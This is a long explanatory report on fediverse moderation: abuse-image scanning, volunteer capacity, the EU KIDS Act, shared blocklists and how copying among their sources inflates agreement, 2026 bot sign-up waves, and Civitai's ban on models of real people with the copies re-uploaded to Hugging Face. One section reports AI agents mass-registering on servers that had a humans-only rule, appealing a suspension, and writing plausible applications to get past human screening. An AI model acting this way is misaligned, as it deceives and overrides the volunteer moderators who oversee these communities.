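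Not knowing about illegal images therefore protects an administrator only until they hear of an attack. Deleting a day's images unseen removes the material quickly, but it destroys possible evidence and leaves the administrator with nothing specific to report. Looking through the images to find the illegal ones is distressing, and a volunteer may not know whether the law permits it. Kissane and Kazemi note that responsibility for removing illegal content falls first on each server's operators and ultimately on local law enforcement.

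Deleting an image at its source removes it from the network only if every other server holding a copy also deletes it. Suppose 300 servers store an image and each has a 99% chance of deleting it, independently of the others. On average, three copies survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Conscientious administrators can therefore delete almost every copy and still leave the image available.

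Better tools can help each server find its copies of an illegal image. In 2025 PieFed, a program similar to Lemmy, introduced a service that uses image fingerprints to find identical or fairly similar images in other posts. According to *Fediverse Report*, a newsletter about the network, any fediverse software can use the service. An administrator who finds one illegal image could then remove its near-duplicates from the same server, but someone must still do the same on every other server.

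### How much abuse material researchers found

A month before the attack, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, had published the first careful measurement of the problem. For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta collected about 325,000 public posts over two days from the 25 largest Mastodon servers they could access.

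The researchers checked images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. Unlike a file hash, a PhotoDNA fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. They also used Google's SafeSearch, which estimates whether an image is sexually explicit, and looked for hashtags and keywords common among people who trade abuse material. They reported PhotoDNA matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

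| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches with known abuse images | 112 |
| Posts with a suspicious hashtag or keyword and an image that SafeSearch confidently rated as explicit | 554 |
| Posts with images or video that used one of the 20 most common hashtags linked to abuse material | 713 |
| Posts without images or video that used one of those hashtags | 1,217 |

The 112 matches are the strongest evidence, because investigators had already identified those images as abuse. They amount to about one match per 2,900 posts, and the first turned up after roughly five minutes. The 554 explicit images are weaker evidence, since SafeSearch does not establish a person's age and a suspicious keyword can appear in an innocent post. Many of the text posts concerned trading material on other sites or grooming children. The categories can overlap, so adding them could overstate the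 total.

PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database, so the researchers probably missed newly made material. But their totals do not measure how often an ordinary user would see such material, because many servers block the worst sources and a few servers can account for a large share of matches. The study also covered Mastodon, not Lemmy, and lasted only two days. It does show that known abuse images were circulating publicly on large servers, where a routine check could have caught them.

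Large commercial platforms commonly run such checks on uploads. Mastodon had no built-in equivalent, so administrators who wanted one had to get access to a scanning service and connect it to their server. IFTAS later tried to provide scanning for volunteer-run servers.

A single image could also take a server offline. In July 2023 The Verge reported on mastodon.xyz, whose sole maintainer moderated it in his spare time and sometimes took a few days to deal with reports. The domain was suspended over abuse material posted there, even though he had acted against it, and users could not reach the server until he found someone to restore the domain.

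### What volunteers can handle

Volunteer-run servers have many moderators relative to their membership. Many teams in Kissane and Kazemi's sample had more than one moderator for every 1,000 members, and the most thinly staffed had one for about 1,800. Kissane and Kazemi estimate that Meta had about one for every 250,000 active users of Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

The comparison overstates the volunteers' capacity in some respects. Meta's moderators were paid, and automated systems removed much material before it reached them, while a volunteer may give an hour in the evening. The number of moderators per member also matters less in an attack like the one on Lemmy, because the attacker does not need to belong to the server and can post at any hour. Having more moderators helps most with disputes that require judgement and familiarity with the community, which is the work Beehaw cared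 about.

Yoel Roth and Samantha Lai examined these limits in *Securing Federated Platforms* (2024). They analysed federated platforms' moderation policies and capabilities and interviewed developers, administrators and moderators in groups. They found that the main barriers to moderation, especially of spam and coordinated manipulation, were underdeveloped technology and the lack of a sustainable way to pay for trust and safety work. They recommended shared responses to the most serious harms, investment in open-source tools, more transparent governance and data sharing between servers.

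The two barriers reinforce each other. Without good tools, volunteers do more work by hand and see more disturbing material. Some then leave, which leaves more work for those who remain. Lemm.ee, one of the largest Lemmy servers, closed at the end of June 2025 after most of its administrators had stepped down, mainly because of burnout (*Fediverse Report*). Its team had struggled to find replacements.

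Funding remained weak in 2026. IFTAS (2026) surveyed more than 420 services with nearly six million accounts and found that 65.5% ran at a monthly loss, which operators covered themselves or through donations, and that 64.8% were informal projects with no legal entity. Administrators of such projects have no company to protect their personal savings from legal claims. The losses are modest, but they leave little money for lawyers or specialist tools.

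### The dispute over the EU KIDS Act

Lawmakers are now considering further duties for these servers. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which the European Parliament and member states are still discussing. Under the proposal, children under 15 could not have an independent account on a social network, and those aged 13 and 14 could use one only under a parent's supervision. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is a small part of the text, which has more than 40 articles and also regulates how services check ages and design their products for children.

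The Act would apply to volunteers who have not had comparable duties until now. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms, already requires platforms to protect minors, but it exempts micro and small enterprises (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission has refused to repeat that exemption because small services can harm children too. The events of 2023 give that argument some support, since small servers ended up storing abuse images, but they do not show that a volunteer running a server for 100 people could meet the same requirements as Instagram.

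Hof (2026), who writes about the fediverse, explains the difficulty in *The Platform, Singular* by imagining a regulator's letter to a social network provider about a draft rule. By default, the rule would hide a child's posts from any user the child has not accepted. Meta has a compliance department to receive the letter, and it controls Instagram's app and servers, so it can hide the posts everywhere on Instagram.

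On the fediverse, the regulator would have to contact tens of thousands of operators, many of whom are hard to identify. That would be slow and expensive, but Hof concedes it is possible in theory. The operators control their servers but usually not the software or the apps, so they cannot meet some requirements themselves. Even an operator who restricts a teenager's posts to accepted followers cannot guarantee that the administrators of those followers' servers will keep their copies of the posts hidden. The operator also could not warn those administrators that an account belongs to a child, because the proposal forbids sharing that information.

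Hof concludes that fediverse operators cannot comply with the Act as proposed. That seems right for a server that federates in the usual way, but an operator could keep children's posts on the home server and send no copies out. Children would then lose contact with most of the network, and that contact is the main reason to join. Compliance also depends on what "service" means in the draft rule. An operator can do a good deal to comply if it means one server, but no operator can comply if it means everyone who can receive the post.

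In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Russmedia case that the operator of a Romanian classified-advertising site had to take measures to prevent others from copying advertisements that contained sensitive personal data. Such a requirement is a problem for the fediverse, where posts reach readers by being copied. Downes (2026) quotes Hof, who counts the ruling among the earlier legal setbacks for the fediverse.

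Fediverse organisations disagree about the remedy. In a joint statement published by the Social Web Foundation (2026) on 1 December, Mastodon and other groups asked lawmakers to replace the age ban, the parental accounts and several other provisions. IFTAS takes no position on age limits, but asks for exemptions for small non-profits and volunteer-run services, and protection for developers whose software other people use to run servers.

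Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, observes that the joint statement and IFTAS also differ over app stores. The joint statement calls the proposed duty to age-rate every app disproportionate, whereas IFTAS argues that parents could restrict access through controls on the child's device and existing app-store ratings. IFTAS's approach would give the work to a few large companies instead of thousands of volunteers. It could keep a child from opening an app, but it would not remove copies of a post already on other servers.

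## Shared blocklists on Mastodon and the work of IFTAS

A new server can exchange posts with thousands of unfamiliar servers from its first day, and volunteer administrators seldom have time to investigate them all. Shared blocklists spare administrators much of this work, but the lists also spread other people's mistakes and preferences, and somebody has to keep each list up to date.

### From a hashtag to importable lists

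Email administrators have shared lists of unwanted senders since the late 1990s, and Twitter users built a tool called The Block Bot in 2012. On the fediverse, two users, Marcia X and Ginger, created the hashtag #FediBlock so people could warn one another about harassing accounts. Gehl credits the hashtag with inspiring several later blocklists.

An administrator who follows #FediBlock still has to judge each warning and enter each block by hand. *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023), an article in the newsletter The Nexus of Privacy, describes this as tedious and error-prone when there are hundreds of problem servers. New administrators often don't know they should do it.

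In early 2023 Mastodon began letting administrators upload blocklists as files, and several people published lists for others to use. Someone known as Oliphant merged the blocklists of several servers into lists of varying strictness. Rohan Kumar, who writes as Seirdy, published a starter list called Tier-0 and a shorter one, FediNuke, for the most notorious servers. Another starter list, Garden Fence, also became popular. A developer called Ro built The Bad Space, a searchable catalogue of servers that put marginalised people at risk. IFTAS published two lists in 2024, Do Not Interact and CARIAD.

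Lemmy administrators can use Fediseer, which records administrators' opinions of other servers. According to *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an administrator can endorse another server, censure it, or guarantee it, which builds a chain of trust against spam. Fediseer does not block anything itself, but an administrator can combine the censures of several trusted servers into a blocklist.

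### Human review and consensus

IFTAS compiles its Do Not Interact list through human review. Reviewers examine how a server is governed, what people commonly post there, how it behaves on the network and where it is hosted. They then label the server with a type of harm from a shared vocabulary. IFTAS lists a server only if it believes that federating with the server poses a significant risk and that IFTAS is extremely unlikely ever to retract the entry.

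IFTAS gives neglected servers more time. Before it adds one to its list of abandoned and unmanaged domains, it reports the spam accounts to the server and waits seven days. If nothing changes, it contacts the administrator on the network and waits another seven days before trying email (IFTAS). The administrator therefore has at least two weeks to respond.

CARIAD is a consensus list that includes a domain when at least 51% of the servers IFTAS observes block it, with each server counted equally. To qualify as a source, a server must have run for at least six months, have blocks of its own and not appear on IFTAS's lists. IFTAS chooses large servers that it considers well moderated, and their blocks affect about half of all Mastodon accounts.

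CARIAD also involves some human judgement. IFTAS reviews each newly eligible domain before listing it, and adds everything on the Do Not Interact list regardless of the count. But the count determines which other domains IFTAS considers, so a dangerous server that few sources have come across will not qualify. A human reviewer could list that server after a single report, but reviewers must look at disturbing material, and administrators who import the list have to trust their judgement.

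Other consensus lists use very different thresholds:

| List | Sources that must block a server | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| The Bad Space | At least 2 | 3,300 |
| Seirdy's Tier-0 | 15 of 27, with some manual changes | 380 |
| Garden Fence | 6 of 7 | 136 |

The lists draw on different sources, so the thresholds do not fully explain the differences in length. Still, a higher threshold leaves out more servers, including harmless ones that a few people dislike and harmful ones that few people have noticed. Garden Fence's documentation warns administrators that they may well want to block other servers too.

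The choice of sources matters as much as the threshold. CARIAD's sources are in North America, western Europe and Southeast Asia, and IFTAS acknowledges that this biases the list towards white people and the global north. Large servers also tend to keep their connections with other servers, though they block small ones more readily. IFTAS states that CARIAD does not protect LGBTQ people, people of colour or other marginalised communities, and recommends it only as a first step.

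### How one judgement can count seven times

A consensus list is more trustworthy than one person's opinion only if its sources make their decisions independently. If a list draws on 20 servers and requires 51% agreement, 11 of them must block a domain before it is listed.

Now suppose that six of the 20 servers automatically import the blocklist of a seventh. When the seventh server's administrator blocks a domain, the other six block it too, and the list counts seven blocks. If four more administrators block the domain, the count reaches 11. Only five administrators have made a separate decision, although the count suggests that 11 agreed, as would have been necessary without the imports.

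CARIAD now comes in versions with thresholds of 51%, 66% and 80%. A higher threshold makes copying less decisive, but the seven linked servers still save a domain's opponents from having to persuade six others:

| Threshold | Blocks needed out of 20 | Other servers needed if all decide separately | Other servers needed if six copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 66% | 14 | 13 | 7 |
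| 80% | 16 | 15 | 9 |

One remedy, which the Nexus of Privacy article attributes to a fediverse user called Hrefna, is to count connected sources as one. In this example, the seven linked servers would become one source, leaving 14 sources, and a domain would need eight separate judgements to reach 51%. The list's maintainer would first have to find out which servers copy from which. A shared list of model files would need the same check.

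Blocking decisions can also spread without software. Some servers share moderators, and some moderators are friends or make decisions together. Many administrators see the same #FediBlock post, and if they block the server it names without checking the claim, their agreement adds no evidence. Some blocklists are compiled from others. Oliphant's current main list combines Seirdy's Tier-0, Garden Fence and IFTAS's Do Not Interact list, so an administrator who finds a server on several lists may be seeing the same decision repeated.

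The servers CARIAD used as sources could also import its list, so blocks copied from the list could help keep a domain on it. Suppose 11 of 20 source servers block a domain, CARIAD lists it, and five of the other servers import the list. The count rises to 16. If five of the original 11 administrators later remove their blocks, the count falls back to 11 and the domain stays listed, even though only six of the remaining blocks were chosen independently.

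IFTAS acknowledges that such imports could slowly push some domains towards 100% agreement, and says it will monitor this and act if necessary. When it wrote the policy, its sources did not unanimously block any domain, and more than half of them shared fewer than 10% of all observed blocks. CARIAD had therefore not brought its sources into full agreement by then, though smaller groups could still have been copying from one another. Copying matters most for domains near a threshold, and would make little difference to the listing of a server as widely blocked as the one the FBI seized, which 92.6% of monitored services had cut off.

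### What moderators want to know about an entry

Gehl identifies three problems with lists of any kind. A list does not include the criteria used to choose its entries. It is binary, since a server is either on it or not. And it can keep growing while people copy it without checking it.

The makers of fediverse blocklists know about these problems and have tried to reduce them. IFTAS and The Bad Space publish their criteria. Oliphant, The Bad Space and IFTAS offer several levels of agreement, so administrators can choose how much to block. Even so, IFTAS's founder, Jaz-Michael King, told Gehl that "blocklists are a terrible tool" and compared them to a hammer in a toolbox with little else in it.

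Zhang and colleagues examined how much information administrators get about blocks. Of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users, only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave any reasons. The largest servers were the most likely to publish a list. Among those with at least 1,000 users, 45% did so, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24. Spam was the most common reason, given by 70% of the 169 servers, followed by harassment or trolling at 50%. About a third cited child abuse material.

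The researchers also compared five shared lists (Tier-0, FediNuke, Garden Fence, CARIAD and Do Not Interact) and four tools for using such lists. Seirdy documents many entries with *receipts*, which are links or screenshots that record specific incidents. But Seirdy does not name the 27 source servers behind Tier-0, and not all of Garden Fence's sources are named. Administrators therefore cannot easily check whether a list's sources are independent.

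Zhang and colleagues then interviewed 12 moderators, including one experienced writer on the fediverse. Some put openness first and waited for reports from their own users before blocking a server. They worried that shared lists would punish new servers whose administrators were still learning. Others preferred to block early. One argued that a mistaken block causes at most a temporary loss of contact, which is less risky than exposing people to harassment. A third approach was to examine each case by hand, which several participants thought was fairer but far too much work. Participants appeared to combine these approaches or switch between them.

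A mistaken block does more harm than supporters of early blocking assume, because Mastodon does not restore follow relationships when an administrator lifts it. The argument for blocking early is stronger for a new server, whose members have few connections to lose. A moderator who valued openness also advised beginners to start out too restrictive and relax later, to avoid burnout.

To find out what would help, the researchers showed participants a prototype that let them filter servers by type of harm, choose whether to suspend or limit each one, and read the reason for a block alongside an example post. Seven of the 12 found the filters useful. Participants also asked for:

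- **Evidence**, including receipts, dates, sources and a note of whether an administrator had copied the block from elsewhere.
- **Likely effects**, such as how many of their own members follow people on the server.
- **Collaboration**, such as votes among moderators or a public list of suspect servers on which administrators could comment.

Such records would address the first two of Gehl's problems, but they take time to write and carry risks. The Nexus of Privacy article points out that receipts can expose a list's maintainer, or people who reported abuse, to legal trouble. They can also leave out the most important part of a dispute. Some administrators block a server because its operator refused to reconsider after a complaint, and a screenshot of the original post does not show that refusal.

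### Wrongful listing and appeals

One of Oliphant's longer lists, unified-max, shows how a harmless block can become harmful when other people copy it. One of its sources was a single-user server whose user had blocked other servers because discussions of sex and romance made them uncomfortable. That was reasonable for a personal server, but unified-max included those blocks, and an administrator called Tyr found their own server, pettingzoo.co, on the list. Tyr argued that distributing such blocks was a form of homophobia because it could cut off sex-positive queer communities.

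Some wrongful listings are deliberate. A 2012 guide to running email blocklists warns of "spite listings", where the operator lists someone for insulting them. In 2018 a Twitter user described a celebrity's popular blocklist that included many transgender people who had made a joke about Star Trek or done nothing at all. According to that user, some independent artists lost all their income from online sales. This is one person's testimony, but it illustrates how a listing can harm people's income as well as limit whom they can talk to.

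Oliphant's appeals process is informal. The administrator of a listed server tries to make amends with the administrators who blocked it. In Oliphant's example, the administrator of a server blocked by eight of ten sources could persuade one of them to relent, which would move the server to a less severe tier. (Gehl says elsewhere that the top tier requires only two blocks, which does not fit this example.) Oliphant says people rarely try this and often repeat the behaviour that got them listed. The Bad Space has an appeal form, and its contributors vote after interviewing the administrator.

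To appeal a CARIAD listing, the server's administrator must email IFTAS from an address at the listed domain, with evidence that the problem is resolved. IFTAS usually handles requests within three business days and charges nothing. It accepts requests only in English, which is an obstacle for administrators in much of the world. Appeals against the Do Not Interact list also look difficult, since IFTAS lists a server there only if it does not expect to change its mind.

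A server that wins an appeal comes off the list, but other servers may still block it. If an administrator imported the list as a file, the old entry stays until someone removes it. Administrators who subscribe through a tool that handles removals can receive the correction automatically, but new mistakes also arrive automatically. The software developer Rich Felker has suggested that such tools should not cut existing relationships without notice.

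### The dispute over The Bad Space

Blocklists that require wide agreement among large servers offer little protection to people whom those servers tend to overlook. The Bad Space, which combines the blocklists of about ten administrators, is meant to fill this gap. It labels servers for harms such as racism, transphobia and ableism, and gives each server a "heat rating" based on the share of those administrators who block it. Other administrators can look up a server or download a list at whatever heat level they choose.

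In 2023, a bitter argument broke out over The Bad Space after a software bug briefly added a prominent LGBT-focused server to the catalogue. Critics called the project "pure concentrated transphobia" and a deliberate attempt to silence LGBTQ+ people. They also feared that its supporters wanted to build it into new Mastodon installations, so that every new administrator would start with its blocks.

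The critics had grounds for concern. A threshold of two sources puts many more servers on the list than a majority rule would, and few administrators could check more than 3,300 entries by hand. If software applied the list by default, a mistake could isolate an LGBT server from people who had never chosen to block it. Such mistakes would be most likely to harm members of a group the list was supposed to protect.

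Supporters replied that stricter criteria for listing servers leave marginalised people exposed to abuse. One Black user, posting as "the people's eva", agreed that administrators needed a better way to get servers removed from lists but refused to accept racist slurs as a consequence of a more cautious approach. The user said their server would not have lasted a month without blocklists. Ro told Gehl that The Bad Space's entries came from many people who had done this work for a long time, and stressed that using it was voluntary.

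The bug shows that The Bad Space could list a server wrongly, but not that its contributors were biased against LGBT people. Testing for bias would mean comparing LGBT-led servers' share of the list with their share of the whole network, and nobody has a census of who leads fediverse servers. Supporters cannot prove that the list is unbiased either. The Nexus of Privacy is sympathetic to The Bad Space and quotes the list's critics only in fragments, which may make their case look weaker than it was.

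Much of the disagreement is about whether failing to block an abusive server is worse than wrongly blocking a harmless one. A low threshold protects more people from abuse but wrongly isolates more servers. Ro makes the list optional, which at least lets each administrator decide between those risks. That safeguard would be much weaker if new servers used the list by default.

### Why CARIAD lists Threads

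Threads is Meta's social network, and its users can exchange posts with the fediverse. CARIAD lists its domain, threads.net, because so many of the observed servers block it. IFTAS warns administrators who want to federate with Threads to allow the domain explicitly before they apply the list.

Many fediverse users object to Meta itself. Hundreds of servers joined the FediPact, an agreement to block any server Meta ran. Zhang and colleagues examined the published reasons of 169 servers and found that 40 servers mentioned Facebook or Meta, while 30 mentioned racism. Some administrators may also block Threads because they expect abuse from its users, but a consensus list combines their blocks with those of administrators who do not want to deal with a large advertising company.

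CARIAD therefore includes servers that administrators blocked because they disagree with the operator, as well as servers they blocked as dangerous. Both can be good reasons to block a server. But an administrator who imports the list as a safety measure also cuts members off from everyone they know on Threads. A higher threshold would not solve this, because a large majority can share an objection to a company. The list would have to include the reasons for each block, as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study requested.

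### Paying for the lists and keeping them current

In early 2025 IFTAS announced that it was closing most of its services after a final appeal for long-term funding failed. *Fediverse Report* described the biggest loss as IFTAS's Content Classification Service, which scanned participating servers for child sexual abuse images and handled reports to the authorities. Many volunteers are not equipped to do this work.

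IFTAS also closed FediCheck, which automatically applied IFTAS's lists to Mastodon servers and removed blocks when IFTAS withdrew an entry. Four of Zhang and colleagues' 12 participants had mentioned using it. One said that the people running a small server like theirs did not have time to update its blocks by hand.

IFTAS kept publishing its lists, since publishing a file costs much less than running a scanning service. In July 2026, IFTAS's *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026) announced that the website for viewing CARIAD would close. The site was already broken, and IFTAS told administrators to stop using it immediately. In its place, IFTAS offered the three CARIAD files, each with a different threshold, and its two human-reviewed lists.

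Administrators can download these files or, with some software, subscribe to them. GoToSocial, another program for running fediverse servers, can import lists automatically. Some of IFTAS's lists are also available through FIRES, a system Emelia Smith developed for distributing moderation recommendations. IFTAS planned to retire the old CARIAD file on 30 September 2026 and asked administrators to update any scripts that relied on it (IFTAS). An administrator who missed the notice could unknowingly keep using an outdated list.

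A new Omnibus file combines the Do Not Interact list, the list of abandoned servers and the 51% version of CARIAD. Administrators can manage one file instead of three, but the file mixes servers that a reviewer considers dangerous with abandoned servers and servers that many administrators dislike. Anyone who applies the file unchanged will block Threads as long as Threads remains on the 51% list.

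### Alerts and the AI agents of 2026

IFTAS also runs an alert service for threats that change too quickly for a blocklist. Its *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)* describes the service's members as administrators, software developers, hosting companies and security specialists, who join by invitation. They exchange information about spam, child abuse material, coordinated deception and attacks on servers. Each alert carries a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, a cybersecurity standard. Red restricts information to the people in the original conversation, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider professional community. Anyone may share an alert marked clear.

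In October 2024, SW-ISAC's alert *Abandoned Servers Continuing to Spam Direct Mentions* (2024) named six servers that were still sending spam and whose administrators had not responded. It recommended blocking them and said that IFTAS would add them to the Do Not Interact list. Domain blocks suited this case because nobody was running the servers.

Shared blocklists are much less suitable when an attacker opens accounts on servers that other people use. By April 2026 IFTAS had counted 2,500 accounts belonging to a pro-Russian propaganda network, up from about 1,400 in January. Blocking every affected server would also have cut off those servers' ordinary users. According to its *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), which it updated as the network grew, IFTAS stopped reporting the accounts to administrators individually because it took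 too long. It offered administrators access to a database of known accounts instead.

On 5 December 2026, IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* reported that the Portal Kombat network had moved its account creation to servers using the AT Protocol, the technology behind Bluesky. The network was again choosing servers with open registration. IFTAS believes that Portal Kombat posts thousands of copies of the same message to fill language models' training data or search results with pro-Russian content.

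AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, caused a similar problem in the summer of 2026. In late August, Szell (2026), of the server datasci.social, reported that AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups there by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added a rule admitting only human users, though Szell did not expect the bots to obey it. In September, jaz (2026), an administrator at Toot Wales, described an agent that appealed against its suspension by arguing that it had done nothing the rules prohibited. The agent also emailed the server's help line.

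Around the same time, someone was creating accounts in bulk on many servers, often with names referring to "Boom Protocol". In *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), IFTAS collected advice for administrators and warned that the attacker had changed tactics several times within days and quickly overcame each defence. One administrator rejected dozens of applications by hand before writing a filter that blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. On 21 September, mastodon admin (2026), who runs the Italian server mastodon.uno, wrote that the attack by AI bots was continuing and had knocked another server, poliverso.org, offline several times.

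It is hard to tell how much of this activity involved language models. IFTAS classes the Boom Protocol wave as account creation by AI agents, but the filter that blocked the 59 attempts matched a common programming library that any simple script might use. The appeal at Toot Wales is better evidence of an agent, though it may have been unrelated to Boom Protocol.

Agents that can write convincingly weaken one of small servers' main defences, which is to ask newcomers why they want to join. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who suspected that a marketing campaign was using a language model to study a Mastodon server and write plausible applications for accounts. Kingsbury did not have the time or energy to screen them all, and knew that mistakenly rejecting a real person would cut them off from a niche community.

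The attacks also made it riskier to share defences in public. IFTAS asked administrators to limit the details they posted publicly, because the attacker might be reading, and to use private groups or email instead. This keeps a defence effective for longer but excludes administrators who don't know the right people. SW-ISAC has the same limitation, since new members need an invitation.

Administrators would like more shared help. Hof reports that in IFTAS's October 2026 survey, 60% of respondents wanted to delegate defence against bots and spam to shared services, and 67% wanted tools that would let trusted people from other servers help moderate theirs. About 27% had felt close to burnout in the past year because of their server work, and another 14% had burned out. The servers that disclosed their finances together spent €85,000 a month and took in €37,000, so they have little to contribute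 to shared services like those IFTAS had to close in 2025.

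## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people and their re-upload to Hugging Face

In May 2025 the model hub Civitai banned models that imitate real people, days after announcing that it had lost its credit card processor. Its users saved copies of many of these models, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under names that did not indicate their purpose. Fediverse administrators can import a list of servers that others have blocked, but model hubs had no comparable list of banned models.

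### What Civitai hosted

Civitai opened in November 2022 as a place to share models that generate images. Most of its models are adapters, which users combine with a suitable image model. To make an adapter that imitates someone, a user trains it on photographs of that person. Anyone with the adapter can then generate new pictures of the person in any setting. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some makers used only 20 photographs, and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

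Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 433 each. Many of the people were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one.

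The researchers then examined 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions and judged that about 2,080 imitated real people, 96% of them women. Before the ban, Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers a larger dataset of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models on Civitai up to 19 January 2025. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters with the platform's "person of interest" flag, about 15% of all adapters. Their total is close to the Oxford one, although it relies on a different label. The two counts must largely cover the same models, so they cannot be added.

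To learn who the models imitated, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two of the three matched on name and country and all three matched on gender. The resulting list had 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men.

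The method works only for people with a public record, so it misses private individuals. Civitai users requested models of such people through "bounties", rewards in the site's virtual currency for making a particular model. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for someone with no significant public presence online.

Neither research team could see what people generated after downloading a model. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but tags are a poor guide to how people used the models. Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people on its site, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, an uploader could satisfy that rule by choosing modest preview images, whatever the model was for.

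### The card processor and the ban

Civitai made money by selling memberships and its virtual currency, Buzz, which users spent on generating images, so it depended on card payment processors. In April 2025, under pressure from those processors, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It still allowed models of real people, but according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it stopped people from earning money from them and made them harder to find.

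Despite these concessions, Civitai lost card payments. It told its users on 19 May that these would stop on 23 May, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). According to LA Weekly, the processor made the decision because it was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) followed on 22 May and announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people, whether film stars or private individuals, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art that showed a character as played by a particular actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders could still access their own files for "a short period of time".

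Civitai said the specialist payment companies it was negotiating with required the change that same week. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual intimate images that the president had signed days earlier. The laws may have influenced the decision, but the payment companies' deadline better explains its speed. The ban also went further than the law did. Two months later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly outlawed distributing tools for making such images.

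Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which credits the figure to Wagner and Cetinic's research. Their paper gives a lower count of 33,804 from four months before the ban. Hawkins and colleagues recorded almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached about 43,000 by late May. Faster growth, or models that nobody had flagged as depicting a real person, could account for the remaining difference.

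### The copies on Hugging Face

Some Civitai users started saving models before the ban. They organised an archive through a group chat in May, when Civitai said that its payment processors would force it to change its rules. The work sped up after Civitai announced the ban on 22 May. By July the group had hundreds of members, who were still tracking down deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face, sometimes in batches with software written for the purpose.

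The uploaders gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Visitors to these pages could not tell whom a model imitated, and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find the model. The archivists kept a separate index that linked each model's original details to its new location.

The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. This is a minimum, because the journalist could find only copies that the archivists had indexed, and others may have been on private computers or other hubs. The ban still had some effect. The copies were harder to find than the originals, and people could no longer openly commission or promote new models of real people on the largest site for them. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual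 pornography, "at least temporarily". Nobody has published download figures from before and after the ban that would test this.

Civitai's April rules may have set off an earlier round of copying. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for harmful uses on eight hubs. They found that many of these models appeared on an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai changed its rules, which they describe as a sudden migration. But that site takes all its entries from other hubs, so its operators could have caused the jump with a single bulk import. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

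### How file hashes led to the copies

Civitai identified each file by its SHA-256 hash, usually written as 64 characters. Wagner and Cetinic still had a record of these hashes after Civitai deleted the models. They gave a 404 Media journalist a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, former address and hash.

Renaming the files did not change their hashes. The journalist found and exposed the copies on Hugging Face by looking up entries from the spreadsheet in the archivists' index, which also helped people find banned models.

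Hugging Face's staff would not have needed the index. They could have compared the researchers' list with the whole site and found every exact copy, including any that the archivists had missed. At 32 bytes per hash, the list's 50,000 hashes take up only 1.6 megabytes.

Accidental matches would be extremely rare, so the risk of wrongly deleting a model comes from which files are on the list. A match shows that Civitai removed the same file, but not that the file breaks Hugging Face's rules.

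The same list would miss any altered copy. Compression rounds a model's parameters, so that 0.1237 might become 0.125, and the hash changes even though the model produces nearly the same face. Model files can also contain notes about their training, and editing those notes changes the hash without affecting the images. If someone merges an adapter into a full model, the result contains no separate adapter file to check against the list. Wang and colleagues found 63 models whose makers openly said they had merged adapters this way. Anyone with 20 photographs of a person can also train a new adapter, which no list of old files would include.

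A tool that recognised altered models, the way PhotoDNA recognises resized photographs, would have to compare the models' parameters or the images they produce. That takes much more computation than comparing hashes.

Hash matching probably suited this case unusually well. The archivists wanted faithful copies, and altering the files would have broken the hash lookup in their own index. If Hugging Face had started deleting models by hash, the archivists would have had a reason to alter the files. A list of adapters also doesn't cover general image tools that need no adapter of the victim. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain prompt.

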